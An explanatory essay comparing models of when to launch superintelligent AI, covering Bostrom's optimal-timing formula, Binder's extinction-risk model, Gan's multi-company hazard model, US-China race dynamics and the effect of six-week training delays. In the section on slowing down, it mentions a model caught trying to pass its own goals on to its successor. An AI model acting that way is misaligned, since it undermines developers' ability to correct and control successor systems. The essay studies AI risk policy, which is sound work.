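Other models concern when to launch a single superintelligent system, meaning an AI far more capable than people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose when to have a dangerous operation. Waiting may make the operation safer, but the patient could die first.

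In the simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful launch would hold death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected value of about 40 years. This compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show that launching now is better than waiting for a lower risk.

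Bostrom next lets the risk fall over time as safety work advances. If it falls exponentially, the best moment to launch is when the risk reaches

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (s + m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and s is the rate at which the risk falls. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and halves every seven years. With Bostrom's life expectancies, p is about 20 percent, and people should wait about nine and a half years. If the risk halves every eight months, they should wait only about three years. If it halves every 70 years, they should launch immediately, since too many of them would die before waiting made much difference. Bostrom likewise finds that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an earlier launch.

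A 2021 model by Damon Binder, which Bostrom summarizes, weighs the risk of the launch against other threats to humanity's survival. In the model, it is best to wait until the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch falls to the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent a year, and the launch risk again starts at 50 percent and halves every seven years, the launch should wait about 40 years, until its risk falls to 1 percent.

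The mathematics is nearly the same in both models, so most of the difference comes from what counts as a loss. Bostrom's model includes a death rate of about 2.5 percent a year for existing people, mostly from ordinary causes, while Binder's calculation counts only events that would end humanity. Other goals and assumptions give other dates. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* estimates that each year of safety research takes one percentage point off an initial AI risk of 50 percent, so delay reduces total risk as long as longer exposure to other existential risks adds less than one percentage point a year.

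Bostrom's results are of little use for working out how to minimize the risk of extinction. In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he planned to analyse this too, but left it for future work to keep the paper from growing longer. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. But Bostrom finds that, for many parameter values, the best strategy is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, rather than to move at maximum speed at every stage.

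Both models treat the launch as a single step, so AI poses no danger while people wait. In Gan's model, a paused company still uses its latest system and is exposed to that system's state hazard. Bostrom's late pause would look less attractive if the system became dangerous as soon as its developers trained it and started using it internally. All these models let safety improve with time. If the launch risk fell only as AI became more capable, postponing the launch would not by itself reduce that risk.

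### The case against slowing down

The most direct objection to a slowdown is that it prolongs exposure to the system in use. This objection is strongest late in development, when that system is already dangerous. The AI Futures Project replies that companies can do more than slow down. A company that catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor can withdraw the model until it has a remedy. Gan's calculation assumes that the latest system stays in use throughout a pause, so it overstates the exposure for a company willing to go back to an older one.

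Competition makes the risk harder to reduce. If only one of the three companies in Gan's model adopts the common rule, the other two cut the share of compute they spend on capability research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the total risk falls to 57 percent instead of 6 percent. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last, because each would gain by breaking it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, requires safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

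The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms, so an American slowdown would slow China too. If China drew close anyway, American companies could speed up again. The group also argues that racing may not preserve the lead, since American companies are far from able to protect their models from foreign governments, and a stolen model would give China the same abilities almost at once.

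In Gan's model, the best common rule that delays development by no more than 12 months still leaves a 47 percent risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* also finds that some policies can reduce the leading country's risk while increasing the world's. A cap on monthly hazard and a requirement to use older AI models for research both do this. They slow the leader late in development, which gives a rival that keeps racing a chance to catch up when its systems are very capable but poorly protected. Minimum compute shares avoid this because they spread the delay more evenly. The late slowdown that the AI Futures Project favours is therefore much riskier without an international agreement.

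An agreement could provide more time, but it becomes harder to maintain as compute accumulates. In the paper's example, a rival six months behind would at first need 12 months to secretly catch up with a paused leader. After two years, it would need less than six, although the gap in capability had not changed. The two countries would therefore have to spend more and more on monitoring, and after about 19 months the cost would exceed what the agreement was worth to one of them. Matched safety research, which each side could verify, would extend that period to about 25 months.

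### A six-week delay in training

The length of a delay can depend on how it is measured. If a company postpones pretraining its next model by six weeks but continues its smaller-scale research, the world might reach a dangerous level of capability only a few days later than it otherwise would have.

The second delay can be much shorter because the other inputs continue to grow. The postponed run can use any algorithmic improvements the company makes and any chips that arrive in the meantime, so the resulting model is more capable than it would have been six weeks earlier.

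Going without the new model's help during those weeks can cause a lasting loss of progress. If that help would have made research 6 percent faster, for example, six weeks without it would set research back by about two and a half days. If another company is going to build the first dangerous system, the delay has even less effect on when that system appears, because other companies continue at their own pace.

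Under Gan's equations, stopping all capability research for six weeks at F = 0 would delay the arrival at F = 1 by only about 15 days, because the company would resume with more compute. Delaying pretraining alone should delay it by even less, because most of the research would continue.

At Gan's fitted productivity, ordinary safety research removes about 11 percent of later hazard in six weeks but only about 0.7 percent in two and a half days. An analyst who used the wrong measure, and entered the six-week delay as six more weeks before each level of capability, would therefore overestimate the safety benefit by a factor of about 16. The company could still reduce the hazard by more than 0.7 percent if it used the six weeks for safety and security work that it would not otherwise have done, but that benefit would come from the additional work and would depend little on when dangerous capabilities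 arrived.
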